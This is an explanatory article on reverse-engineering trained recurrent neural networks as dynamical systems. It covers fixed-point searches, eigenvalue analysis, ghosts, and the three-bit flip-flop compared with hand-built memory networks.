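# Explaining trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and what hand-built networks show about learned ones

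## What does it mean to explain a recurrent network as a dynamical system?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At every step, it uses the same weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another) to compute a new internal state from its current state and the current input. Because the state carries over, the output can depend on inputs from many steps earlier. Recurrent networks therefore suit tasks that unfold in time, such as remembering a signal or producing a rhythm. Neuroscientists also use them as models of brain circuits.

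Training a network to perform such a task does not show how the network performs it. The weights can all be inspected, but a network of 1,000 fully connected units has a million of them, and reading them one by one explains very little. An alternative is to treat the network as a dynamical system, which Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as a set of variables and the rules for how their values change over time. This kind of explanation describes where the network's state goes from each starting point and how that motion produces the right output.

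### The update rule

In discrete time the rule is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

Here h(t) is the state, the list of all hidden-unit values at step t; x(t) is the input; and F is a function determined by the weights. In the simplest recurrent network, F multiplies the state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant to each unit and passes the result through a nonlinear function, typically one that flattens out at large values (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*). Another matrix turns the state into the output.

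Much of the literature works in continuous time instead. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, whose method most later work follows, use the equation

dx/dt = −x + J r(x) + B u.

The letter x now denotes the state, and u the input. The matrix J holds the weights between units, r(x) applies a function such as tanh to each unit's activity, and B holds the input weights. The term −x is a leak. Without input or feedback, each unit's activity decays towards zero, losing about 63% of its value in one unit of time. Any longer memory has to come from J r(x), the network's feedback onto itself.

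Advancing the continuous equation in steps of one time unit turns it into a discrete-time network, because the leak exactly removes the old state and leaves x(t+1) = J r(x(t)) + B u(t). Some papers apply the nonlinear function after summing the inputs rather than before, but Beer (2021) points out in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that a change of variables converts one version into the other.

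### Landmarks in state space

The state of a network with N units is a list of N numbers, or a point in an N-dimensional state space. As the network runs, the point traces a trajectory. If the input stays constant, the update rule assigns every point an arrow giving the direction and speed of motion from there. Nobody can draw a field of arrows in a thousand dimensions, but a few landmarks often determine its overall shape.

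The most useful states to identify are fixed points, which the update leaves unchanged, so F(h, x) = h in discrete time and dx/dt = 0 in continuous time. A fixed point is stable if nearby states return to it, and unstable if at least some move away. Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. Another is a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state travels around indefinitely, as in a network that generates a rhythm.

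Sussillo and Barak illustrate how these ideas fit together with a system of only two variables, dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. With x₁ plotted horizontally and x₂ vertically, the system has stable fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Between them, at the origin, is a saddle, which is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. States approach the origin along a steep line that falls from upper left to lower right, and they leave it along a shallow line that rises towards the right. A trajectory that starts near the steep line therefore moves towards the origin, slows down, and then turns away towards one of the two stable points.

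The states that flow exactly into the saddle form a curve called a separatrix. In the strip where x₁ lies between −1 and 1, every state to the right of the curve ends at (1, ½) and every state to the left ends at (−1, −½), so each side lies in the basin of attraction of its stable point.

Two more landmarks, line attractors and plane attractors, can store quantities that vary by degree. A line attractor is a line of fixed points that draws in states from either side but causes no motion along the line. The state stays wherever on the line an input has left it, so its position can store a graded value such as an angle. A plane attractor can store two such values at once. Trained networks often have slow points instead of exact fixed points. At a slow point the state does move, but too little during the task to do harm. Sussillo and Barak include slow points in their analysis because few realistic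 tasks require infinite memory or precision.

All of these landmarks depend on the input. When the input changes, so do the arrows, and the fixed points may shift or vanish. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) gives an example from an image classifier, the Continuous Thought Machine. The conditions inside that network change at every internal step, so each step has its own fixed point, and the state follows the moving point about one step behind. The paper also found attracting fixed points in an untrained copy of the network, so finding an attractor in a trained network does not prove that training created it.

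### A memory made of one unit

A single unit that feeds back onto itself is enough to show most of this. With no input, its equation is

dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x),

where w is the strength of the feedback. The fixed points are the values at which feedback and leak balance, x = w tanh(x). For w below 1 the feedback is always too weak to match the leak, so the only fixed point is x = 0. It is stable, and whatever value the unit starts with, it ends up at zero. Such a unit forgets.

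At w = 2 there are three fixed points: 0 and, approximately, +1.915 and −1.915. Their stability depends on the derivative of the right-hand side, −1 + w(1 − tanh²(x)), which gives the rate at which a small displacement from a fixed point grows or shrinks. At the two outer points it is about −0.83, so small displacements die away within a few units of time. At 0 it is +1, so displacements grow. A unit that starts at +0.01 rises to +1.915, and one that starts at −0.01 falls to −1.915, so the unit stores one bit. The two outer points are attractors, the positive and negative numbers are their basins, and 0 is the separatrix.

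The unit needs an input to store a new bit. Suppose it sits at +1.915 and a constant input u pushes it downwards. If u is weaker than about −0.53, the upper fixed point only shifts, and the bit survives however long the input lasts. A stronger input removes the upper fixed point, and the state starts to fall. With u = −1, the state takes about 3.1 units of time to reach 0, and if the input stops sooner, the state climbs back to +1.915. The position of the separatrix therefore explains which pulses flip the bit, which a list of correct answers would not show.

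The discrete version, x(t+1) = 2 tanh(x(t)), has the same three fixed points, but a fixed point is now stable if the derivative of the update there lies between −1 and 1. The derivative is about 0.17 at the outer points, which are stable, and 2 at the origin, which is unstable. In a network of many units, the derivative becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of each unit's update with respect to each unit's value. Its eigenvectors, or modes, are patterns of activity that evolve independently close to the fixed point, and each eigenvalue gives the rate at which activity along its mode decays, grows or rotates.

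Without the tanh, the same unit becomes a different kind of memory, with the equation dx/dt = (w − 1)x. At w = 1 the feedback cancels the leak and every value of x is a fixed point, so the unit has a line attractor and can hold any number. With an input u, the equation becomes dx/dt = u, so the unit sums its input over time and is an integrator. But this requires w to be exactly 1. At w = 0.99 every value other than zero is only a slow point, and the stored number falls to half in about 69 units of time. At w = 1.01 it grows without limit. The one-bit memory works for any w above 1, since it then has two attractors.

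### Writing the weights or training them

A network with dynamics like these can be built by hand or trained. In a hand-built network, a person chooses the weights so that the network solves the task by a method known in advance. The classic example is the associative memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). Its units are either on or off. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the weight between each pair of units to the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Each unit then repeatedly switches on or off according to whether its weighted input exceeds a threshold. Because the weight between two units is the same in both directions, a quantity that Hopfield called the energy can only fall as units switch, so the network must eventually stop changing. If there are few patterns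 compared with units, almost every stored pattern is a stable state that nearby states move toward, so a network that starts from a slightly damaged copy of a pattern usually restores it.

The network does not always settle into a stored memory. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in one of those patterns, while 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The formula for the weights had created attractors that its designer did not intend. We can therefore know how someone chose the weights without knowing everything the network will do. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) later extended the scheme to units with continuous values and stated the general view that the motion of the state through state space describes the computation.

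The other standard example is the brain circuit that keeps the eyes still between movements, which requires a stored record of their position. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) reinterpreted existing data as evidence that the circuit's activity patterns form an attracting line of fixed points. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* describes the circuit as turning commands for eye velocity into commands for eye position, which is integration. Models of the circuit work like the linear unit above, spread over many neurons, and require the same precise tuning.

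The second way is training. In gradient training, a person specifies the desired outputs and an error measure, and an algorithm calculates how the error would change with each weight. It then repeatedly adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For a recurrent network, the calculation treats the time steps as successive layers with shared weights and applies the chain rule backwards through them. This multiplies together one Jacobian per step, and as Al Mubasher and Awad explain, such products tend to shrink towards zero or explode as sequences get longer. In the one-bit memory, the attraction to the stable points that protects the bit also removes most of the signal that training relies on. Each discrete step at those points contributes a factor of about 0.17, so after ten steps the influence of a small early change has fallen to less than two parts in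 a hundred million.

Training specifies which function a network should perform but not its mechanism, meaning how that particular network computes its output. Sussillo and Barak start from this point. Suppose the task is to hold +1 or −1 for ten units of time. The tanh unit with w = 2 can do this with two attractors. The linear unit with w = 0.99 has neither attractor, but it loses less than a tenth of its value in that time, so both units would score perfectly if only the sign of the output were read. A test would need a longer delay or added noise to distinguish them.

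Khona and Fiete distinguish two problems. The forward problem is to work out which attractors a given set of weights produces. The inverse problem is to find weights that produce the desired attractors. The designer of a hand-built network solves the inverse problem by reasoning. Training also has to find suitable weights, but it does so by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on the task, without producing a line of reasoning that explains them. Anyone who wants to understand the trained network then has to solve the forward problem.

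Researchers took up that problem for small networks in the 1990s. Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined elementary analysis with numerical studies of networks that were then coming into use as simple nervous systems for artificial agents. His 2021 paper continues this work by finding the weights and inputs at which fixed points appear, vanish or change stability in circuits of one to four units. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, studied tasks that a finite-state machine can perform. Such a machine has a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each input symbol. Casey proved that any recurrent network that performs such a task must organise its state space to mirror the states of the smallest machine that can do it. For instance, a network that reports whether a sequence has contained an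 odd or an even number of 1s must keep its states for odd separate from its states for even. For these tasks, the function determines part of the mechanism, but not the weights or the position of those states.

Sussillo and Barak extended the approach to trained networks of 100 to 1,000 units by searching numerically for fixed and slow points, and their search is still in use. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) applies it to networks that hold discrete memories without fixed-point attractors. These networks show that the single unit's two-attractor design is not the only way to hold discrete memories, even though it suits the task well.

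What does a particular trained network do between its input and its output? If someone has already designed a network that solves the same task, does the design help answer that question, or does it only show that one solution exists?

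## How are fixed points found, and what does linearising around them show?

The simplest way to find a network's fixed points is to hold its input constant and run it until it settles. This finds stable fixed points, although a network with a limit cycle may circle forever. It does not find saddles, because unless the run starts exactly on the separatrix, the state moves away exponentially fast along a repelling direction. Running the equations backwards finds points that repel in all directions, but it also misses saddles, because their attracting directions become repelling. Sussillo and Barak particularly wanted to find saddles, because a saddle with a single repelling direction can collect states from a large region and send them to two different attractors.

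### Searching for slow states

Their solution was to stop following the network's own motion and to search for states where the motion is slow. Write v(x) for the velocity dx/dt at state x under a constant input. The search minimises

q(x) = ½|v(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points, whether they attract, repel or do both. Close to a fixed point the velocity is roughly Mδ, where δ is the displacement from the point and M is the Jacobian, so q is roughly ½|Mδ|². That quantity cannot fall below zero in any direction, so even a saddle lies at the bottom of a valley in q.

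The two-variable system from the previous section, dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂, shows how running a system differs from minimising q. Here q = ½[(1 − x₁²)²x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²]. Running the system from (0.3, −0.1) leads to the attractor (1, ½), but following q downhill from the same state leads to the origin, which is the saddle. From (0.8, 0.3), both procedures end at (1, ½). The fixed point that a search finds therefore depends on where it starts, so one search is not enough.

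The full procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose an input and hold it constant. Sussillo and Barak set brief input pulses to zero, because they wanted to know what the network does after a pulse. They kept a constant input that told a network which frequency to produce. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, follow the same rule: inputs that define the task condition stay on, and pulses and noise go to zero.
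2. Run the network on its task and pick starting states at random from those it visits. Sussillo and Barak used 600 for a three-bit memory, while *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000.
3. Minimise q numerically from each starting state.
4. Sort the results by their final value of q into fixed points, local minima and slow points.
5. Merge duplicates, since searches that reach the same point still differ in their last digits. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, treat two points as one only if every coordinate agrees to within 2⁻²¹, about 5 × 10⁻⁷.
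6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, and then its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

In discrete time the displacement in one step, F(h, x) − h, takes the place of the velocity, and the rest stays the same.

The fixed points a search finds can depend on the input chosen for it. In the one-unit memory, an input of −1 leaves only one of the three fixed points, so a search with the pulse switched on would suggest that the unit cannot store a bit. Sussillo and Barak searched the frequency network under 51 constant inputs and found that each had its own fixed point, which did not exist without that input.

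### How slow is slow enough?

Sussillo and Barak count a state as a fixed point if q is about at the numerical tolerance of the search. If the search gets stuck at a clearly larger value, it has found only a local minimum of speed. To collect slow points, they instead stop each search once q falls below a chosen cutoff. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that we should expect slow points in trained networks, because training exposes a network to only a finite stretch of time.

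Researchers have not settled on a standard cutoff for counting a point as fixed. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses 10⁻⁸ for text classifiers. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) sets no fixed number but requires a speed orders of magnitude below the network's normal speed. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranks roughly 1,000 candidates and computes eigenvalues at the slowest 100, regardless of how slow they are.

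We also can't compare the numbers directly, because papers define q differently. Yamaguti and Nakamura leave out the factor of ½, and *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) divides the squared speed by the number of units. Whether a cutoff is strict enough depends on the length of the task. If q is half the squared speed, a value of 10⁻⁸ means a speed of about 0.00014 per step. At that speed the state moves 0.014 in 100 steps, which is probably harmless, but 1.4 in 10,000 steps, which could easily erase a memory.

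### What the eigenvalues say

Near a fixed point h* of a discrete-time network, the update is approximately linear:

h(t+1) − h* ≈ M(h(t) − h*).

Each step multiplies the activity along a mode by that mode's eigenvalue λ. The activity decays if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A complex eigenvalue also rotates the activity by the argument of λ at each step. The time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, is the number of steps in which activity shrinks or grows by a factor of e. It is about 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999, so two modes whose eigenvalues look identical on a plot can differ tenfold in how long they preserve information.

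In continuous time, a mode decays if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. The time constant of the decay is one over the absolute value of that real part.

For the two-variable system, the Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At the origin these become (0, 1) and (½, −1), so the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0 and are about 0.37 and −1.37. They have opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle. States approach it along a steep line, with eigenvector (1, −1.37), and leave along a shallow line, with eigenvector (1, 0.37). A displacement shrinks by a factor of e in 0.73 units of time along the steep line and grows by the same factor in 2.7 units along the shallow line.

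At (1, ½) the rows of the Jacobian are (−1, 0) and (½, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1, so the point is stable. However, the eigenvalues don't show that some units can temporarily move away from their resting values. If we displace x₁ by a small amount d, the displacement decays as d·e^(−t), but meanwhile it pushes x₂ away from rest. The error in x₂ reaches 0.18d after one unit of time, then dies away.

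### What an input writes into a mode

A right eigenvector r, which is an eigenvector in the usual sense, gives a mode's pattern across the units. The left eigenvector, a row vector ℓ for which ℓM = λℓ, determines which inputs excite the mode. If we scale ℓ so that ℓ·r = 1, an input that pushes the state by b puts the amount ℓ·b into the mode. After t steps, the mode contributes λᵗ(ℓ·b)r to the state.

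A mode's left and right eigenvectors point the same way if the Jacobian is symmetric, but trained networks rarely have symmetric Jacobians. For example, a two-unit network whose update matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, ½) has eigenvalues 1 and ½, so one mode holds its value indefinitely. That mode's right eigenvector is (1, 0) and its left eigenvector is (1, 2). If the second unit alone receives an input of 1, the state goes from (0, 1) to (1, ½), then (1.5, ¼), and settles at (2, 0). The first unit ends up storing twice the input to the second.

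Pushing the state by (2, −1) instead changes the first unit, which holds the memory, by 2. But the product of this push with the left eigenvector is 2 − 2 = 0, so nothing enters the lasting mode, and the state halves at every step, decaying to zero. Someone who looked only at the right eigenvector would predict both outcomes wrongly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed both vectors to describe networks that add up a noisy input, because the input arrives along one direction and the network represents the total along another.

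The left eigenvector is also useful at saddles. At the origin of the two-variable system, the left eigenvector of the repelling mode is proportional to (1, 0.73). Near the origin, the sign of x₁ + 0.73x₂ therefore determines which attractor the state will reach, and the line x₁ + 0.73x₂ = 0 approximates the separatrix. For example, the state (0.3, −0.1) gives a sum of about +0.23, which agrees with its ending at (1, ½).

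### When can we trust the linear approximation?

Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for a displacement δ around a candidate point x*:

|Mδ| > |v(x*)| and |Mδ| > ½|δ v″(x*) δ|.

The left-hand side is the linear term. It must be larger than any leftover velocity at the point itself, which sets a minimum size for δ, and larger than the quadratic term, which sets a maximum. In the quadratic term, v″ holds the second derivatives of the velocity. An exact fixed point has no leftover velocity, so the minimum disappears. Around a slow point both limits apply, so the usable region is more like a ring.

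These requirements are weak, because a linear term only slightly larger than the quadratic one will give poor predictions, and higher-order terms can matter too. For example, the quadratic term is zero at the origin of the two-variable system, but the linear formula still overestimates dx₁/dt by about a tenth at x₁ = 0.3.

The 2013 frequency network was a demanding test of linearisation because its state circles far from any fixed point. It had 200 units and produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies the input specified. Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of each cycle. Around each fixed point, two modes rotate and slowly grow, while the other 198 decay. The rotation rate calculated from the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. Along every trajectory, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

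Yamaguti and Nakamura got a similar but less exact match in 2026. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four frequency bands, and examined the fixed points of one in detail. Two fixed points, both at zero input, had growing modes with eigenvalues of magnitude 1.008 and 1.011. Linearising around them predicted frequencies of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When the network ran freely, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, so the predictions were 4% and 7.5% too high. The linear approximation cannot predict the size of the oscillation, because a growing mode in a linear system grows forever, while in the network the nonlinear function stops the growth.

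Sussillo and Barak also tried to replace a whole network with linear pieces. The network had 100 units and reported the average of the last two input pulses. They collected 2,000 slow points and, at every moment, moved the state according to the linear approximation around the nearest one. They then compared the result with the real network after a new pulse. The mean squared difference was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the older value, which the network has to shift into a second slot. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses between −1 and 1. The linear pieces reproduce the general movement, but an error of 0.27 is large, and the network's own mean squared error on the task was only around 10⁻⁷.

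### Ghosts

A search can also end at a local minimum of q where no fixed point exists. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

When a is negative, this system has two fixed points, at x₁ = x₂ = ½ ± √(−a), one stable and the other a saddle. They merge as a rises to zero. For positive a there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), which Sussillo and Barak call the ghost of a fixed point. Both components of the velocity there are −a/2, so q = a²/4.

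The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2. (The preprint gives the second as −√2, but multiplying the matrix by its eigenvector (1, −1) gives (−2, 2).) States therefore move quickly towards the diagonal line through the ghost and then drift slowly along it. For small a, getting past the ghost takes about 2π/√a units of time, which is 63 units for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. A network whose task lasts 20 units could use this slow drift as a memory, and you could not tell from its performance that the fixed point is missing.

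The linear approximation describes the fast approach to the diagonal well, but it is less reliable for motion along the diagonal. Mδ is zero in that direction, so neither inequality can hold. The approximation predicts a constant drift, which is accurate only while (x₁ − ½)² is small compared with a. Beyond that range, the state speeds up.

At any minimum of q where the velocity v is nonzero, the Jacobian M must have a zero eigenvalue. This is because the gradient of q is Mᵀv, the transposed Jacobian times the velocity, and it must be zero at a minimum. So if a search stops at a state with nonzero velocity and the Jacobian there has no eigenvalue near zero, the search has probably not finished.

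Ghosts also mean that a small q does not prove a fixed point exists. With a = 10⁻⁵, the ghost has q = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so it would pass as a fixed point under a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, although the system has none. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that two of their own points, with q around 10⁻²¹, may have been ghosts. They argue that the difference has no practical effect at such values, which seems right for any task of ordinary length.

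### Software, and searches that go further

Early programs for this kind of analysis used derivatives worked out by hand for one type of network. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that uses automatic differentiation instead, so it can handle any architecture whose update the software can differentiate. The user supplies the starting states and constant inputs, and the toolbox returns the points it finds and their Jacobians. The ecosyste.ms software index entry for *FixedPointFinder* lists support for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main neural network libraries. The entry also includes a warning that the toolbox's tests, which compare its results with known fixed points, stopped working after package upgrades in 2022–2023. The rest should still run, but it would be sensible to try it first on a network whose fixed points are known, such as the one-unit memory.

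The toolbox still searches locally. It can show that a particular state is slow, but it cannot rule out other fixed points, however many starting states the user supplies. It could easily miss a saddle far from every visited state.

For some networks, fixed points can be found exactly, without a cutoff. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks with the update z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + b, where max(z, 0) leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In any region of state space where the same units are positive, the update is linear, so ordinary algebra can solve for a fixed point. A network with N units has 2ᴺ of these regions, and the solution for a region is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in that region.

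A single unit is enough to illustrate SCYFI, the search algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues. Let z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − max(z(t), 0) + 1. If we guess that z is negative at the fixed point, the max term is zero and the equation becomes z = 0.5z + 1. Its solution, z = 2, is positive, which contradicts the guess. SCYFI then moves to the region containing that solution, where z is positive and the equation is z = −0.5z + 1. The solution there, z = ⅔, is positive as required, so it is a true fixed point. Because each equation is solved exactly, there is no numerical tolerance to choose.

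SCYFI can find cycles of several steps in the same way. Minimising q for a single step would miss them. Eisenmann and colleagues applied SCYFI to a network trained on recordings from a rodent neuron. The network had about a million linear regions, and the algorithm found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. In small systems, its results matched the solutions they had worked out by algebra. Each point it finds is exact, but it may not find every point. The algorithm jumps between regions from random starts, and it almost surely finds everything if it restarts often enough, but the user can't tell how many restarts are enough. Eisenmann and colleagues proved stronger results only under particular conditions on the weights. The method also cannot handle tanh networks, which have no linear regions.

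Katz and Reggia use a different method that does work for tanh. They choose a direction c and consider all the states where the velocity is parallel to c, a set they call a directional fiber. It contains every fixed point, because a velocity of zero counts as parallel to any c, and for most choices of c it forms curves that a program can follow. In the two-variable system, take c = (1, 0). The velocity is parallel to c wherever dx₂/dt = 0, which is the line x₂ = x₁/2. Along this line dx₁/dt is ½x₁(1 − x₁²), which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Following the line once finds both attractors and the saddle, without having to guess starting points.

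The method requires a curve without crossings, but with c = (0, 1) the fiber consists of three lines that cross one another. For tanh networks with an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia prove that a short enough step always lands where a perfect tracing of the curve would have, so the program cannot accidentally jump to another branch. But a fiber may consist of separate pieces, and following one piece does not reveal fixed points on the others.

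Katz and Reggia compared their method, which follows a fiber, with an existing local solver that looks for minima of speed. In one network of 64 units, their method found 694 fixed points that the local solver missed, and the local solver found 476 that their method missed.

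## How do saddles and basins make a memory?

A search for fixed points produces a list of states and their eigenvalues. To explain a computation, we also need to know what each state does for the task. The standard example is the three-bit flip-flop, a memory task Sussillo and Barak used to test their method in 2013.

### The flip-flop task

The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, but at random moments it delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must take the sign of the last pulse on its own input, hold it until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives, and ignore the other two inputs. If the outputs are (−1, −1, −1) and a +1 pulse arrives on the first input, they must change to (1, −1, −1). A second +1 pulse on that input should change nothing. The three outputs have eight possible combinations, so the network needs eight memories. From each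 one, a pulse can flip any of the three outputs, which makes 24 switches.

Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 tanh units with random connections and fed the three outputs back into the network. They trained it with the FORCE rule, which Sussillo and Abbott published in 2009. Here it adjusts only the 3,000 output weights and leaves the million random weights between units fixed. Because the outputs feed back, changing the output weights also changes how the units drive one another. Unlike gradient training, FORCE does not calculate derivatives backwards through the time steps.

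With the input at zero, searches from 600 of the states the trained network visited while switching found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one repelling direction and 999 attracting ones, and the other two have four repelling directions each.

The attractors hold the memories, and the saddles determine when the network switches between them. States that start on opposite sides of a saddle move to different memories. The two points with four repelling directions seem to connect three memories each, but Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

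To check that the network uses the saddles, they studied the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. After weak pulses, the state returned to the old memory. As the pulse grew, the path came closer to a saddle, until the state crossed over and settled at the new memory.

Part of this result was inevitable. If a weak pulse fails to flip the bit and a strong one succeeds, some pulse in between must leave the state exactly on the boundary between the two basins, where it can't reach either memory. The experiment also showed that this state moves toward a particular saddle that the search had already found. The network may still switch without passing close to the saddle, since a full-sized pulse can carry the state well past the boundary.

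The switch is also easy to miss in a plot. Researchers usually plot the activity of such networks along its first few principal components, the directions in which it varies most. In this network, those directions separate the eight memories, but the pulses push the state in other directions, so Sussillo and Barak had to add the input direction to their plot to show the switch.

### The same memory built by hand

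Three copies of the one-unit memory from the first section also solve the task. Each unit receives one input, and none of them are connected to each other:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + 2 tanh(xᵢ) + uᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3.

Without input, each unit has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±1.915. Any combination of these is a fixed point of the whole network, so the network has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. Each coordinate at 0 adds a repelling direction, and each nonzero coordinate adds an attracting one.

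The fixed points form a cube whose eight corners are the attractors. The midpoints of the 12 edges are saddles with one repelling direction, the centres of the six faces are saddles with two, and the centre of the cube repels in all three directions. A pulse on one input moves the state along an edge, so in this network every single-bit flip that starts from a resting memory passes straight through a saddle.

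The trained network and the cube have nearly the same number of points, 26 and 27, but the points differ in type. The trained network has 16 saddles with one repelling direction, while the cube has 12, one for each pair of memories that differ in a single bit. Sussillo and Barak report that some pairs of memories in the trained network have more than one saddle between them. The trained network also has points with four repelling directions, which is impossible in a network of three units.

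The list of 26 fixed points also can't be complete, because the total must be odd. The network has no constant terms, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so without input, reversing the sign of a state reverses its velocity. Fixed points therefore come in mirror-image pairs, except for the one with every unit at zero, which is its own mirror image.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem provides a more informative check. It applies because the leak pulls all very large states inwards. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of repelling directions, including none, and −1 if it has an odd number. As long as no fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, the sum must be 1. The cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, as required, but the 26 points found in the trained network give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6. The search must therefore have missed at least seven fixed points, so the network has at least 33, and the near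 match with the hand-built version is a coincidence.

The missing points probably lie far from the states where the searches began, so they may not matter much for the switches. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) also showed that a search can miss points, using a network whose 17 fixed points were known from an exact method. With the same number of matrix inversions as that method, an approximate search generally did not find all 17.

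Some hand-built networks have extra saddles, so extra saddles alone don't show that a network was trained. Sussillo and Barak contrast the extra saddles in their trained network with networks designed to store eight patterns, which have none. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, built flip-flops by hand in two ways. Their first design uses one unit per bit and has at most 3ᵏ fixed points for k bits, like the cube. Their second uses a pair of units per bit. Each pair updates as x(t+1) = tanh(Bx(t) + input), where B has rows (1.1, 4) and (−s, 4).

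For s between 0 and about 2.15, each pair has two attractors, two saddles and a repelling point at the origin. Increasing s moves each saddle towards an attractor, so the designer can choose how easily the bit flips. At about 2.15, the saddles merge with the attractors and the memory disappears. Three pairs have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 fixed points, including 24 saddles with one repelling direction, two for each pair of neighbouring memories.

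| Repelling directions | Hand-built, three units | Hand-built, three pairs | Trained, 1,000 units (points found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 125 | 26 |

All three networks solve the same task and each has eight attractors, but the two hand-built networks otherwise differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the trained one. An extra saddle is therefore not evidence of training. It is not necessarily redundant either, because in the paired design the saddle nearer to a memory largely determines how hard that memory is to leave.

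Later networks trained by gradient descent also store the bits in eight attractors. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues described a representative network that had eight stable points, and saddles with one, two or three repelling directions, the same types as in the cube. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) trained several architectures on the original task, and every network that reached a mean squared error below 0.01 had eight stable fixed points. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues again found eight in 64-unit networks, but they could then change the weights so that the fixed points disappeared while the network still solved the task. The 2013 analysis covered only one flip-flop network, so we can't tell whether its points with four repelling directions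 came from the FORCE rule, the random connections or chance.

### Mapping the basins

Saddles with one repelling direction matter most because the states that flow into such a saddle can divide the state space. Dividing a space of N dimensions takes a boundary of N − 1 dimensions, just as it takes a curve to divide a plane and a surface to divide a room. The states that flow into the saddle form a set with N − 1 dimensions, called its stable manifold. Close to the saddle, this is the flat separatrix that the left eigenvector gives, but further away it usually curves.

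A saddle with two repelling directions has a stable manifold of only N − 2 dimensions, too few to separate two basins. In the cube, the plane x₁ = 0 separates the memories whose first bit is +1 from those whose first bit is −1. This plane contains the midpoints of four parallel edges, and each midpoint is a saddle that attracts one quarter of the plane. The quarters meet along lines, and states on those lines flow to saddles with two repelling directions or to the cube's centre.

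We can find out which memories a saddle connects by starting the network near it and seeing where the state goes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this 100 times for each fixed point and recorded how often the state reached each of the others. In the resulting graph, arrows run from saddles to memories, and every unstable point had at least two outgoing arrows, which led to nearby stable points. The graph shows which basins touch near a saddle, but not where their boundaries run further out.

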